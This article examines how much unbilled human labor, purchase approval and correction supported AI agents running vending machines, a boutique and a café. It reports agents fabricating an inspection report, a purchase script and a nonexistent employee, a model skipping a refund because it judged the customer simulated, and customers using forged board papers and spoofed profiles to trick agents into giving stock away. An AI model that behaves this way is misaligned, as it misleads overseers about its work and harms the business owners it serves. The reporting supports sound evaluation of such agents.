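# Human labor and intervention in AI-run vending and shop trials

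## The trials and the kinds of help people gave

Since early 2025, two San Francisco companies have let AI systems run small businesses that sell goods to real customers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude family of language models, provided the first model and the first site, a lunchroom in its office. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI systems behave when they work alone for long stretches, provided the equipment, the software and much of the labor. The trials began with one office fridge and spread to other offices, then to a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. In each trial, an AI chose the stock and set the prices, while people did much of the other work.

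Accounts differ somewhat on how much people helped run the businesses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes these businesses as having no human "decision-makers". Anthropic wrote in *Project Vend* (2025), which covers the second round of vending trials, that the agents "still needed a great deal of human support". Both statements can be true, since a person can carry a crate without deciding what goes in it. But someone who approves each purchase, or talks the agent out of a bad contract, is making decisions as well as giving support.

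### Agents, scaffolding and the two companies

A language model on its own turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when people give it a goal, tools and a memory and let it act over many steps. At each step, it reads new input, picks a tool and continues from the result. The scaffolding is the set of prompts, tools, memory and procedures that people build around the model so it can do the job.

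The first shop had a fairly simple setup. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's June 2025 account of the trial, reproduces part of the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. The model was told that it owned a vending machine, that it should make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, which the staff nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, an office chat program. It kept notes on balances and cash flow because the shop's full history would have overflowed its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

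Claudius also had an email tool for contacting wholesalers and requesting physical labor from Andon Labs, a small company. The tool could not send real email. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler, though nobody made this apparent to Claudius.

Andon Labs was founded in 2023 and has a team of ten, according to *Andon Labs*, its profile on the site of Y Combinator, a startup investor that backed it. The profile advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", meaning that no person has to approve a step before it happens, and calls the safety such people provide a mirage. In practice, Andon Labs has been more careful. In its *Safety Report* (August 2025), a review of its vending machines, the company said it still required a person at the final purchasing step and planned to keep people in the loop for high-stakes actions until the models could withstand manipulation.

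### Why they left the simulation

Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending business, came before the real fridge. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) recalled that most tests in 2024 asked a model single questions, while he and his co-founder wanted to know whether a model could sustain a long task. They doubted that any model could run an ordinary company, but a vending machine seemed just about possible.

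Anthropic ran a real shop for economic reasons. It argued that models' usefulness depends on how long they can work without human intervention, for days or weeks, and that a small office shop would be a good preliminary test. Andon Labs was more concerned about danger. According to technews (2026), in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, a Japanese summary of a post by the company, it had spent about two years asking when AI systems would be able to acquire resources in the real world by themselves. Such a system might make goods cheaper and start new kinds of business under human supervision, but if it had its own aims, it could spend its earnings on pursuing them.

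Another reason to use real customers, more pressing now than it was then, is that models often recognize a simulation and behave differently in it. In one run Petersson described, Claude Fable, a later Anthropic model, reasoned that it could skip a refund for a defective item because the customer was simulated and nobody would be hurt. Real customers remove that justification, but they also make a trial very hard to repeat. Some of the businesses also changed models or software partway through, and Petersson conceded that the stories from the shops are anecdotes and hard to study scientifically.

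### The trials in order

- Early 2025, for about a month: Project Vend, phase one. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The trial was under way on March 31 and April 1.
- By August 2025: Andon Labs had installed seven machines in the offices of AI companies and their neighbors in the industry. They had used six different language models and served more than 500 people.
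- Up to December 2025: Project Vend, phase two. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the business, which gained a second machine in San Francisco and new ones in New York and London. Anthropic published its account on December 18 and noted that no clean break separates the two phases, because work on the software never stopped.
- Late 2025: the *Wall Street Journal* machine. Anthropic handed Claudius over to the newspaper's reporters, who talked it into giving away its stock.
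- April 10, 2026: Andon Market, a boutique on Union Street in San Francisco. Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* identifies the manager as Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6.
- April 18, 2026: Andon Café, in the Vasastan district of Stockholm, by the date in IASPoint's *Andon Labs* (2026). Its agent, Mona, did not run on Claude. Andon Labs started the café with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and later switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.5.
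- September 2026: Andon Labs opened Pion, the platform behind its shops, to outside users.
- November 30, 2026: Make Me a Million-Bench, a 77-hour contest between AI-run web businesses on Pion.

The store and the café both still seem to be open, as Andon Labs' website listed them in December 2026. Neither has made money yet. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who said the store started with $100,000 and was down to $60,000 by September.

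Pion gives an agent email, a phone, banking, a browser and a secure place to run programs. Its users can hand over an existing business or an idea for one. Andon Labs released it as a research preview with a waiting list, and wanted experiments in far more industries than it could manage by itself. According to technews, the company accepts that large numbers of unattended businesses could cause more accidents, and wants strong automatic monitoring in place first. Pion also makes human work slightly harder to count, because its users get ready-made what Andon Labs' engineers had to build for the earlier shops, and that labor is easier to overlook.

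The contest that followed came closest to a trial without help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that nobody was allowed to help them. All fifteen businesses lost money. Astra won with no sales and an average loss of $89 per business. Andon Labs' results page, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, shows that one of the worse results came from a site selling same-day funeral programs, which made two sales and lost $503.

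The businesses were new and operated online, so their results don't show what happens to a shop when its helpers leave. Three days is also very little time for any company to earn back its advertising. Even here, each business came with a US bank account, a debit card and payment processing, which some person or company presumably had to arrange.

### What Project Vend earned

Phase one lost money. Anthropic's chart shows that the shop's net value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes, a running joke among the staff, and then sold them at a loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius if it were going into the office vending business.

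Phase two went much better. Anthropic combined profits across all the locations, and the total rose until loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. Most of the optimism about AI shopkeepers comes from this result, but I think it shows only that most weeks were profitable by late 2025.

A combined figure can hide one machine's losses. In August 2025, Andon Labs wrote that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" from its team. That review also covered other companies' machines and other models, so it does not contradict Anthropic's chart, but it suggests that the improvement came late in the year. Technews reports that by the end of 2025, Andon Labs judged that the best models could run a vending machine at a profit.

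By August, the seven machines had brought in a little over $14,000 in total revenue, before subtracting the cost of the goods. A few weeks of an engineer's unbilled time could be worth more than any margin on those sales.

### The kinds of help

Human support means any work by people that the shop depended on, whether or not the agent asked or paid for it. Physical work is the clearest case, because an agent has no hands. People carry, stock and inspect goods, and in the café they make and serve orders. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that at Andon Market, the agent Luna handles hiring, inventory and pricing while attendants greet customers and restock the shelves.

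In purchase approval, the agent chooses an order and a person either approves it or places it. In phase two, Anthropic deliberately gave Claudius a web browser for comparing suppliers but no means of payment, so the agent always had to check with someone before it bought anything.

An intervention goes further by changing or reversing a decision the agent has made or is about to make. If it stops a bad deal, the money the shop would probably have lost is a prevented loss. Prevented losses don't appear in the accounts, and estimating them requires guessing what the agent would have done next.

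People also changed the agent. Between the two phases, they replaced the model, added a customer database and a display of what each item had cost, and told Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic counted these required procedures among its most effective changes. A reset is a more abrupt change that restarts the agent or restores its memory, role or accounts to an earlier or chosen state.

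Customers also helped, sometimes without meaning to take part in running the shop. One Anthropic employee suggested taking pre-orders for unusual items, and Claudius turned the idea into a "Custom Concierge" service. Some customers, often the same ones who helped, were red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. Andon Labs usually saw several attempts a day at every machine. Losses from those attempts are poor evidence of how the shop would do with ordinary customers, so correcting the accounts for them would improve the agent's results.

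Legal standing is an easy form of help to overlook because it takes little daily effort. Andon Labs signed the store's three-year lease, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, and the café's lease, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Luna can choose whom to hire for the store, but Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay.

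### Help the agent asked for, and help it did not

Under the phase one prompt, Andon Labs would charge Claudius by the hour for physical labor, but Claudius could ask questions for free. By August 2025, the company's agents could request help with both ordering and physical tasks for a fee. This paid help resembles work that any shop buys from a contractor, and it can appear in the accounts as a cost.

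The agent could also request advice, but the shop did not pay for it. Andon Market has a similar arrangement, though its terms are less clear. In the store's post *On Running a Real Business*, published in the agent's name, Luna reports making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and asking "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is uncertain.

People also gave help that no agent had requested. Engineers rewrote the prompts on their own initiative, and in the summer of 2025 Andon Labs' staff could still check almost every customer conversation by hand. During phase two, Claudius and a second agent acting as its chief executive were ready to agree on a fixed price for onions months in advance. An Anthropic employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

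Uninvited help counts most against an agent's autonomy. Human shopkeepers hire movers and consult accountants, and knowing when to do so is part of the job. In the onion case, neither agent had noticed a problem. Free work inflates profit whether or not the agent asked for it. The restated profit is therefore the reported profit minus the cost of unbilled human work and other uncharged costs, corrected for known distortions such as red teaming. Even the billed work is hard for outsiders to price, because Anthropic published the prompt with a placeholder for the hourly rate.

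## Restocking, delivery and other physical work

In Vending-Bench, the simulated business that came before the real fridge, the main agent gave physical tasks to a second agent, which could restock the machine, change its prices and collect the cash. Andon Labs designed the test with a real shop in mind. Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund said a person would do the second agent's work in a real business, in an August 2025 interview for The Cognitive Revolution podcast titled *Autonomous Organizations*.

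Moving from the simulation to a real shop took little programming but added much more work for people. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast from June 2026, the founders recalled reusing almost all of the simulation's code and finishing the first version of Project Vend in about three days. Restocking, which an agent could do with a command in the simulation, now required somebody to take the goods to Anthropic's office.

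### One order, from request to fridge

During phase one, an Anthropic employee asked Claudius whether it could stock Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk. Claudius searched the web and quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. Anthropic does not say whether any Chocomel reached the fridge, but the route such an order would have taken is fairly clear.

Claudius arranged restocking by sending messages. It emailed what it took to be a wholesaler, but the message went to Andon Labs, whose staff also helped place and pay for orders. A retailer then shipped the goods. Once they arrived, Claudius would ask Andon Labs to pick them up and load the machine. Claudius would then tell the buyer and handle the payment. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* reproduces Anthropic's diagram of the process, in which retailers deliver the products and Andon Labs handles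 the inventory and stocking.

Goods may have gone into storage before they reached the fridge. The system prompt gave Claudius two addresses, one for the machine and one for a "home office and main inventory". The storage site could hold about 30 of each product, and the machine about 10 per slot. Someone therefore had to receive the boxes, put them away and later carry some of the contents to the lunchroom. Anthropic explicitly confirms only the last job, saying that Andon Labs employees came to the office periodically to restock. The same people probably received and stored the goods too, since the diagram shows the inventory as belonging to Andon Labs.

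The people who restocked the fridge probably inspected it as well. The prompt listed inspection beside restocking as a task that Andon Labs could perform, but Anthropic's account mentions no separate inspection visits, and anyone filling a small fridge would see what was in it. It is less clear who counted the stock in phase one. Claudius tracked inventory and reordered when products ran low, but it worked from records, and a person had to check that they matched the shelves.

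Customers took what they wanted from the fridge or the baskets on top, rang it up on the iPad and paid. Claudius also accepted payment through Venmo, a phone app for sending money. In an ordinary vending machine, a motor releases the item after the payment clears, but this shop relied on trust because nothing physically stopped customers from leaving without paying. One of the Latent Space hosts, who saw the shop in June 2025, remembered a security camera meant to discourage it.

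Special orders complicated handling because each parcel had to reach a specific person. Backlund said that the San Francisco shop had since added shelves and floor space, and that Andon Labs designed its newer machines with drawers because people ordered so many custom items. Customers used Slack to tell Claudius when something was late.

### The hourly fee

The hourly charge in the phase one prompt was sensible in theory because it gave the agent a reason to combine small jobs into one visit. Questions were free, so the agent had no reason to avoid asking for advice.

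Labor was not always distinct from answering questions, though. If Claudius asked how many cans of cola were left, someone had to look in the fridge, and it was unclear from the prompt whether this counted as a paid inspection or as part of a free answer.

It is also unclear whether Andon Labs ever deducted the fee from the shop's balance. No public account gives the rate, the number of hours or any deduction. Maras (2025) states in *Will AI replace traditional vending?*, a vending trade article, that Andon Labs' employees charged a set hourly fee. But his description of the trial closely follows Anthropic's post and adds no figures, so he may have based this claim only on the prompt.

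The chart of Claudius's finances from March 13 to April 17, 2025 isn't much help in identifying labor charges either. The Decoder attributes the drops to the purchase of metal cubes and an attempt to boost sales, and a modest weekly labor charge could easily go unnoticed among changes of that size.

Andon Labs could have skipped the charge for restocking labor without anyone noticing. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that the agent's bank account was an entry in the company's own database, where customers' card payments appeared as income. Billing Claudius for an hour of restocking would have meant lowering that balance. The fee may have been deducted from the shop's money, or it may only have been a line in the prompt that encouraged the agent to economize. Outsiders cannot tell whether phase one's loss includes any labor unless Andon Labs publishes the ledger.

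Claudius behaved as though it had a contractor it could dismiss. On March 31, it made up a conversation about restocking with a "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". The journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus writes in *What Is Claude?* that customers had been complaining about unfulfilled orders, and that Claudius emailed Andon Labs' management about the "unprofessional language and tone" of an employee who was supposed to be helping. Backlund thought his own short Slack messages had prompted the complaint, and said Claudius announced that it would look for a new "physical task company".

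Claudius never had to find a worker itself. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, asked what would happen if Andon Labs went on strike, and whether Claudius could hire someone through an odd-jobs website such as TaskRabbit. Backlund thought it "could definitely figure it out". He may be right, because hiring a worker online mostly involves searching and writing messages, but he also made clear that Andon Labs wasn't going to stop looking after the fridge. The shop in Anthropic's lunchroom therefore shows how an agent uses helpers who are already there. The later store and café hired clerks and baristas.

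### More offices and a laser

Phase two added machines, and each one needed somebody nearby. Andon Labs built the equipment and kept the fridges and shelves stocked. Anthropic also thanked Keir Bradwell and Allison Lattanzio for doing the same "in their respective offices". It did not say which offices, but New York and London were the only locations outside San Francisco, so each of them presumably looked after one.

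The original prompt set out a different arrangement, in which Andon Labs was at least nominally a contractor with a price. When office staff fill a fridge between other duties, their work is harder to find in any accounts, and Anthropic does not mention a charge for it in New York or London. The machines' combined profits could therefore include sales that depended on two people whose time cost the shop nothing.

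The physical work in San Francisco also included etching logos onto tungsten cubes. Phase two added an agent called Clothius, which worked alongside Claudius and designed and ordered custom merchandise. Requests included tungsten cubes with logos, and the shop had regularly lost money on the cubes before. Clothius sold some types at a profit, but not all. Anthropic wrote that this became "markedly easier" after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and began adding the logos in-house.

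The laser presumably helped because engraving the cubes in-house was cheaper than paying an outside engraver, but a person had to load each cube, run the job and take the cube out. Anthropic gives no price for the laser and no estimate of the operator's time, and it does not suggest that the shop paid for either. If Andon Labs absorbed both costs, some of the profit on the cubes was a subsidy. Buying equipment to do a supplier's work in-house is also a fairly important business decision, and Anthropic does not credit the agents with making it.

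### The seven machines in August 2025

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* gives the widest view of the arrangement because it covers all seven machines the company had installed by late August 2025, not just those at Anthropic. Paid help had continued after phase one, at least as a policy, and had expanded to include ordering.

Andon Labs wrote only that it "may help" when an agent asked, which suggests that someone at the company could refuse a request. It did not state its rate or how much it had collected.

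Andon Labs labeled the review's headline figure of "$14,000+" as "total sales (not profits)". That averages about $2,000 a machine, or $28 for each of the roughly 500 users, although the machines had not all been running for the same length of time. The figure gives some indication of demand for the products, but it doesn't show whether the shops could have afforded to pay the people who stocked them.

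One episode from the same review hints at what happened when those people were away. Andon Labs handled refunds by hand, and for a while its team did not respond as customers asked for their money back. The deployment's chief executive agent, which ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, recorded more than 30 minutes of "ZERO labor response" and declared a "nuclear payment" crisis. It then kept writing about the problem, filling its records with notes and tasks of no practical use, while customers still had to wait for a person. The episode involved refunds rather than physical work, so it differed from the restocking strike Labenz had imagined.

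### People as the agent's eyes

The agents needed people to look at things as well as carry them. The best description comes from Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal*, who ran the newspaper's machine for three weeks in late 2025. The Greek newspaper To Vima republished her article. The machine was a cabinet with a large fridge bolted to its side and a touchscreen for payment. It had no sensors or door locks, so Claudius couldn't tell from the hardware what was happening to its stock. Stern received the deliveries, loaded the shelves and logged the contents. She also bolted a makeshift security camera to the top, but otherwise the machine relied on customers' honesty.

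Claudius's inventory records therefore came from what Stern typed in and what customers rang up. If she miscounted, or if somebody took a bag of chips without paying, the records would be wrong until a person checked the shelf. A simulation doesn't have this problem, because the program that sells the goods also keeps the count.

Several incidents show that an agent could find out little for itself. During phase two, an Anthropic employee told Claudius that several people had been taking items from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves to demand payment, but it had no way of identifying the thieves. It also couldn't confirm the thefts, so it would have had trouble telling a false report from a true one.

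Claudius could also miss spoiled food. On a first visit to the lunchroom, Lewis-Kraus found a "moldering bag of russet potatoes" among the chilled goods. An inventory system would still count the bag, so the record could be accurate even though the potatoes were unfit to sell. Whoever restocked the fridge could have thrown them out or told Claudius about them, but apparently had done neither.

Agents sometimes reported physical work that nobody had done. Stern once found a colleague searching the side of the newspaper's machine for cash that Claudius claimed to have left there. In another deployment, Petersson asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, for its latest monthly safety inspection document. There had been no inspection, but the agent made up a document with a date, a finding of no fire hazards and some "minor wear on cabinet hinges" that somebody had supposedly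 fixed.

Petersson told Latent Space that bureaucracy at the AI labs made it impossible to give the agents there a camera, which would have been an obvious remedy. The machines had security cameras, but those were for catching people who didn't pay. Andon Labs had more freedom in its own office, where it gave a camera, a phone number and internet access to Bengt, an agent developed from the ones that run the vending machines.

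Even with a camera, an agent might have misunderstood some of what it saw. Andon Labs had given models 20 photographs of an apartment's interior and asked them to draw the floor plan. As of June 2026, Petersson said, none had done significantly better than chance. But counting cans on a shelf is much easier than drawing a floor plan, and a decent picture of the fridge would probably have been enough for an agent to notice an empty slot. The equipment and the office rules limited what the agents could see at least as much as the models did.

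### What a vending company does

VendingMarketWatch's *Can AI run a successful vending business?* (2025) noted that Claudius had to email people to restock its machine but otherwise took on many of an operator's responsibilities. Needing a stocker does not count against Claudius as a manager, because human labor is normal in the vending trade. An owner with several machines may also work from a desk and send someone else to restock them.

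Maras was less willing to treat the office fridge as a vending business. Commercial operators run routes on which a worker services many machines, and they depend on spreading the cost of staff and warehouses across all the machines. They also have to plan the routes, maintain the hardware, limit wasted products and guard against theft by employees. Project Vend's first shop was a single fridge that a partner company looked after, so Claudius had hardly any of this to manage.

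Claudius avoided some of the hardest parts of the business because Andon Labs supplied the equipment and the staff. But it also missed the savings that make the business viable, since sending a driver to fill only one small fridge is expensive, however well the manager chooses the snacks.

Commercial operators also have better information than Claudius did. Many use vending management software, which collects sales and operating data from machines remotely, and some newer coolers have cameras that detect what a shopper picks up. Maras cites an executive at Reyes Coca-Cola Bottling who told a 2018 trade show that AI analysis had cut restocking trips by 15% over two years while revenue rose 6%. Counting restocking trips would also suit Project Vend, since deciding when to restock was one of Claudius's main duties, but neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs has published the number of visits their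 staff made.

Farmer's Fridge, which sells fresh meals from refrigerated machines, advertises on its website that its trained installers, technicians and stockists take care of everything for the host. It also promises that the machine won't sell a meal that is no longer fresh.

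## Who placed and paid for the orders

Claudius chose what Anthropic's office shop sold, but Anthropic's two published accounts describe no means for it to pay a supplier. In both phases, a person handled some step between its decision and the purchase. That person might have questioned the order or only typed in a delivery address. Which of these the person did matters a great deal in judging how well the agent could run a shop.

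### Phase one: the undisclosed wholesaler

To place an order in phase one, Claudius searched the real web and then wrote an email to a wholesaler. The email step was simulated because the email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment. The message went to Andon Labs, whose staff helped buy the goods from a retailer.

The arrangement resembled Vending-Bench, in which other language models played the suppliers. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that their instructions were little more than to answer emails as the supplier of a certain product. Nobody had prompted them to be difficult or dishonest, although he thought that would be worth trying. In the office shop, people played the suppliers, but they were partners in the trial and had no reason to cheat Claudius either.

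Real wholesalers are harder to deal with because they may ignore an email from a stranger, turn down a customer with no trading history, or take the money and send nothing. Many also set a minimum order, which would have been awkward for a shop with so little storage. Deliveries could still be late because Andon Labs had to wait for real retailers to ship the goods. But any complaint Claudius made to its supplier about a delay went to Andon Labs, so Claudius never had to get an uncooperative company to send a late parcel.

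Claudius may also have paid more for its stock than an ordinary vending operator would. It had instructions in its system prompt to buy from wholesalers, but the goods came from retailers, which usually charge more, and Andon Labs may have passed on the retail price. Anthropic does not say what prices Andon Labs quoted or whether it added a markup.

Claudius still had to choose the goods, quantities and prices, and it made its expensive mistakes in those choices. According to Anthropic, a customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. A tougher wholesaler would not have prevented either mistake, so phase one's loss is fairly good evidence that Claudius managed the shop badly. A profit would have been weaker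 evidence that it managed the shop well, because it did not have to deal with a real supplier.

Andon Labs could presumably have refused the large order of cubes, but it let the order through. That was reasonable, because the trial was meant to find out what Claudius would do, and the cubes could have been profitable at a higher price. Still, the decision to allow the order suggests that the people buying the goods in phase one were mostly carrying out Claudius's decisions.

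Anthropic conceded that parts of the setup were "somewhat deceptive", and gave the example that Claudius had been told it was using email when it was using Slack. Andon Labs' hidden role as wholesaler mattered more for the business. When Claudius threatened to replace Andon Labs as its restocking service, it had not been told that the company was also its supplier.

### Phase two: a browser but no way to pay

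Andon Labs seems to have replaced the simulated email tool with real email by August 2025, at least in some deployments. Its *Safety Report* described a customer who pretended to have $1 million to spend on new language-processing algorithms. The agent wrote an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some, but a person reviewed the email and stopped it. That would have been unnecessary if the tool could not send anything.

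In phase two at Anthropic, Claudius researched a requested product in its web browser and quoted a price. It could also create a payment link and collect the customer's money before ordering. It could not buy the product on its own, because Anthropic had withheld a payment interface "to ensure it always checked with a human before making purchases".

Under the phase two rule, Claudius could not have bought even a can of cola without a person, so some descriptions of the business overstate its independence. Lichtenberg wrote that the premise of the Anthropic machine was to let an agent run a business "with no human input", which may have been the ambition.

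The payment links protected the shop from customers who ordered something and then refused to pay. They may also have made it slightly harder to turn an order down, because refusing a purchase after the customer had paid meant refunding the customer.

### Clicking the button and judging the order

In a conversation in the *Safety Report*, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 told Backlund that it used a script to fill an Amazon shopping cart and stop at the final button, which a person had to click. Backlund doubted that the script existed, and Andon Labs concluded that the agent had invented it. When Backlund questioned it further, the agent offered to share only product links and cart details from then on. It then asked for "a card holder" to order a $299 Apple Watch.

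The invented script made the human job look smaller than it was. Because the script didn't exist, someone had to open the product page, fill the cart, enter the address and pay. If nobody billed the shop for that time, the restated profit should account for its cost.

Human help with placing and paying for orders is weak evidence that the agent couldn't manage without people, because filling in a checkout page requires no business judgment and Anthropic withheld the payment interface as a precaution. If a person buys whatever the agent asks for, the agent has effectively made the decision. A person who considers whether the shop should buy the item at all shares the decision with the agent, along with some of the credit for a good month.

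In the best example of the check preventing a loss, some people persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. They had created a Slack profile identical to an employee's, and Andon Labs' software showed its agents only users' names. Andon Labs never placed an order, which it credited to its rule that a person had to complete every purchase. A MacBook costs roughly $1,000, so buying 15 would have cost more than the seven machines' total sales by then.

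But it isn't clear what the person did. Somebody may have read the order and refused it, or the fraud may have been discovered before anyone read the order. Either way, the agent had already accepted the deal, and it could probably have bought the laptops if it had had its own card.

### What a check on purchases could miss

A person reviewing an order could catch an illegal product, a duplicate or an absurd quantity. But Claudius could quote a price below cost, give a discount or promise a refund without placing an order, so the review did not cover many of its most persistent mistakes.

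The *Safety Report* describes a deployment in which the agent agreed to sell a customer $50,000 in store credit for $1,000, and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Andon Labs called this a direct loss of $49,000. But the shop would have lost that much only if it had bought goods for the customer to spend the credit on, and a person could still have refused to buy them. This check could not stop the agent from making a foolish promise, but it limited how much real money the promise could cost.

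The onion contract could have avoided the check for much longer. Seymour Cash, the agent acting as Claudius's chief executive, proposed that the customer buy 400 pounds of onions directly in January and then settle the difference from a fixed price with the shop. The shop would not have ordered any onions, so no one would have had a purchase to approve.

### How often people said no

Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs reports how many orders people refused, reduced or sent back with a question. This is probably the most useful number missing from the accounts of phase two. If Andon Labs' staff approved hundreds of orders and never refused one, Claudius could probably have had its own payment card with little change in the results, except for an occasional disastrous purchase. If they refused one in ten, the profit chart reflects purchases that people had already filtered.

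The chart looks the same in both cases because it doesn't show prevented losses. Even a complete count would need some interpretation. A person may refuse an order because the item is out of stock, or approve a bad one because it is funny.

Anthropic did publish figures for approvals by Seymour Cash, another AI agent, which denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and granted about eight times as many. Seymour had also announced that all financial decisions needed its consent. But it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and, by Anthropic's account, shared many of its blind spots. Even after Seymour approved a purchase, a person still had to make it. Anthropic could presumably have counted the human decisions too, at least those that people made on Slack.

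### An approved PlayStation

The *Wall Street Journal* trial shows that a person's approval of a purchase can mean little. Climateer Investing's *The Wall Street Journal Let AI Run An Office Vending Machine* (2025), a blog post that reproduces much of Stern's article, includes a list of Claudius's duties that is missing from To Vima's copy. In the first version of the newspaper's setup, Stern had to approve each purchase.

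Purchases for the machine during that period included a PlayStation 5, a live betta fish and bottles of Manischewitz wine. Stern writes that Claudius approved them, but under the newspaper's rule, she must have approved them too. She had little reason to refuse, since she was there to see what the agent would do and unusual orders made for a more interesting article. The newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

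Wilkins, in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine*, treats the bankruptcy as proof that an AI making anyone a lot of money "remains a fantasy", and mentions the human approval only in passing. Claudius is to blame for choosing a PlayStation for a snack machine and for giving it away. But a person also had to approve the purchase, and an ordinary office manager would probably have refused. The loss is therefore better evidence about Claudius's judgment than about what a supervised agent would cost a normal business.

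In the second version, Claudius could place individual orders of up to $80 without a person's approval. It started with $1,000, enough for 12 orders at that limit. A person would have had to approve another PlayStation, but probably not a betta fish. The limit could not prevent the second collapse, when a reporter used forged board papers to persuade both agents to make everything free.

The $80 allowance is also an exception to Anthropic's statement that its phase two agent always checked with a person. Anthropic published it on December 18, 2025, the same day as Stern's article, and described the newspaper trial without mentioning the allowance. The rule evidently applied to the machines in Anthropic's own offices, but not to every shop using the phase two setup.

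### Cards and accounts of their own

By June 2026, the agents at Anthropic could complete purchases themselves. Backlund told Latent Space that they could buy from Amazon through "computer use", in which a model operates a web page much as a person would. A couple of weeks earlier, Seymour had instructed Claudius not to buy something so that Seymour could handle the purchase itself. Claudius had already started the checkout and finished it before reading the message. Seymour complained that this was the third time Claudius had disobeyed.

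No person appears in Backlund's account of that purchase. The only objection came from another agent, too late to stop the purchase. Backlund did not mention the item's price or a spending limit, so the order may have been within an allowance like the newspaper's.

Bengt, the agent in Andon Labs' own office, had even more freedom. ZenML's *Long-Running Autonomous Agent Evaluation in Simulated and Real-World Business Environments* (2026), a summary of the Latent Space interview, describes its spending authority as unrestricted, although the company monitored it closely. Such monitoring can reveal a bad order after payment, when the shop has to cancel it or return the goods, but someone has to notice the problem. Backlund said the team skimmed the logs, sometimes had models read them, and was probably missing some things.

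At Andon Market, the AI agent Luna had a budget but did not need approval for each order. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna had a corporate credit card and only two parameters, to spend less than $100,000 and to turn a profit. In its own post for Andon Market, Luna reported ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards without prior approval. Luna's account is weak evidence of its independence, especially since other agents from the same company have made up scripts and inspection reports, but it is consistent with SFist's report.

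An agent could spend quickly under those terms. The founders gave Good Morning America early figures for Luna, which had spent around $15,000 on inventory and sold only $2,000 worth of goods, while the rent was around $7,500 a month. A new shop has to fill its shelves before it can sell much, so the gap does not prove that the orders were bad.

At the Stockholm café, Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier of disposable goods in 48 hours, which PYMNTS reports wasted $106 in delivery fees. Petersson attributed the café's ordering problems to Mona's context window, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026). He said that once earlier orders fell out of the window, Mona completely forgot having placed them. A person approving each order would probably have noticed the repetition well before the tenth,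 so it seems unlikely that anyone was approving them.

The café's budget still limited total spending. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that by early May the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of goods since mid-April and had less than $5,000 of its original money left.

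## How staff corrected mistakes as they happened

Claudius made many of its mistakes in conversation, where a check on purchases could not catch them, and people corrected it by writing back. Anthropic wrote that its phase two agents needed "a great deal of human support", partly for carrying and stacking, and partly for getting out of "sticky situations" with customers.

Correcting an agent's mistake usually took one or two Slack messages from someone who happened to be reading. Anthropic describes no case from either phase in which an agent had asked for the correction.

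### A discount for nearly everyone

During phase one, Claudius gave Anthropic employees 25% off. One of them asked whether that was wise when "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". Claudius already had the information behind this question, since the shop stood in Anthropic's lunchroom, its customers wrote from Anthropic's Slack, and Claudius set the prices.

A 25% discount that almost every customer gets amounts to a lower price, and the shop would have had to raise its list prices by a third to bring in the same money. For example, a snack that costs the shop $2 and sells for $2.50 makes a profit of 50 cents. With the discount, it sells for about $1.88, and the shop loses 12 cents.

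Claudius told the employee that this was an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced that it would simplify its prices and drop discount codes, but it was offering the codes again within days. The employee's intervention therefore prevented a few days of discounts at most.

Anthropic blamed memory for some of phase one's trouble, and speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. Both explanations fit here. An agent that gives in easily will accept an argument against discounts and then grant one to the next person who asks. The decision to stop discounts could also have dropped out of Claudius's context window unless it wrote the decision down and later read the note, and Anthropic does not say whether it did.

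Sometimes a correction had no effect. A customer pointed out that Claudius was selling Coke Zero for $3.00 beside an employee fridge where the same drink was free. This was useful to know because Claudius could not see the fridge, but it kept selling the Coke Zero as before.

Petersson described a similar failure to The Cognitive Revolution, though in that case a program made the correction. An agent with roughly $1,600 tried to buy five items at about $500 each, and the software rejected the order because the balance was too low. The agent then bought three, apparently without evaluating whether it should spend that much, and was left with about $100.

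### The Venmo account that did not exist

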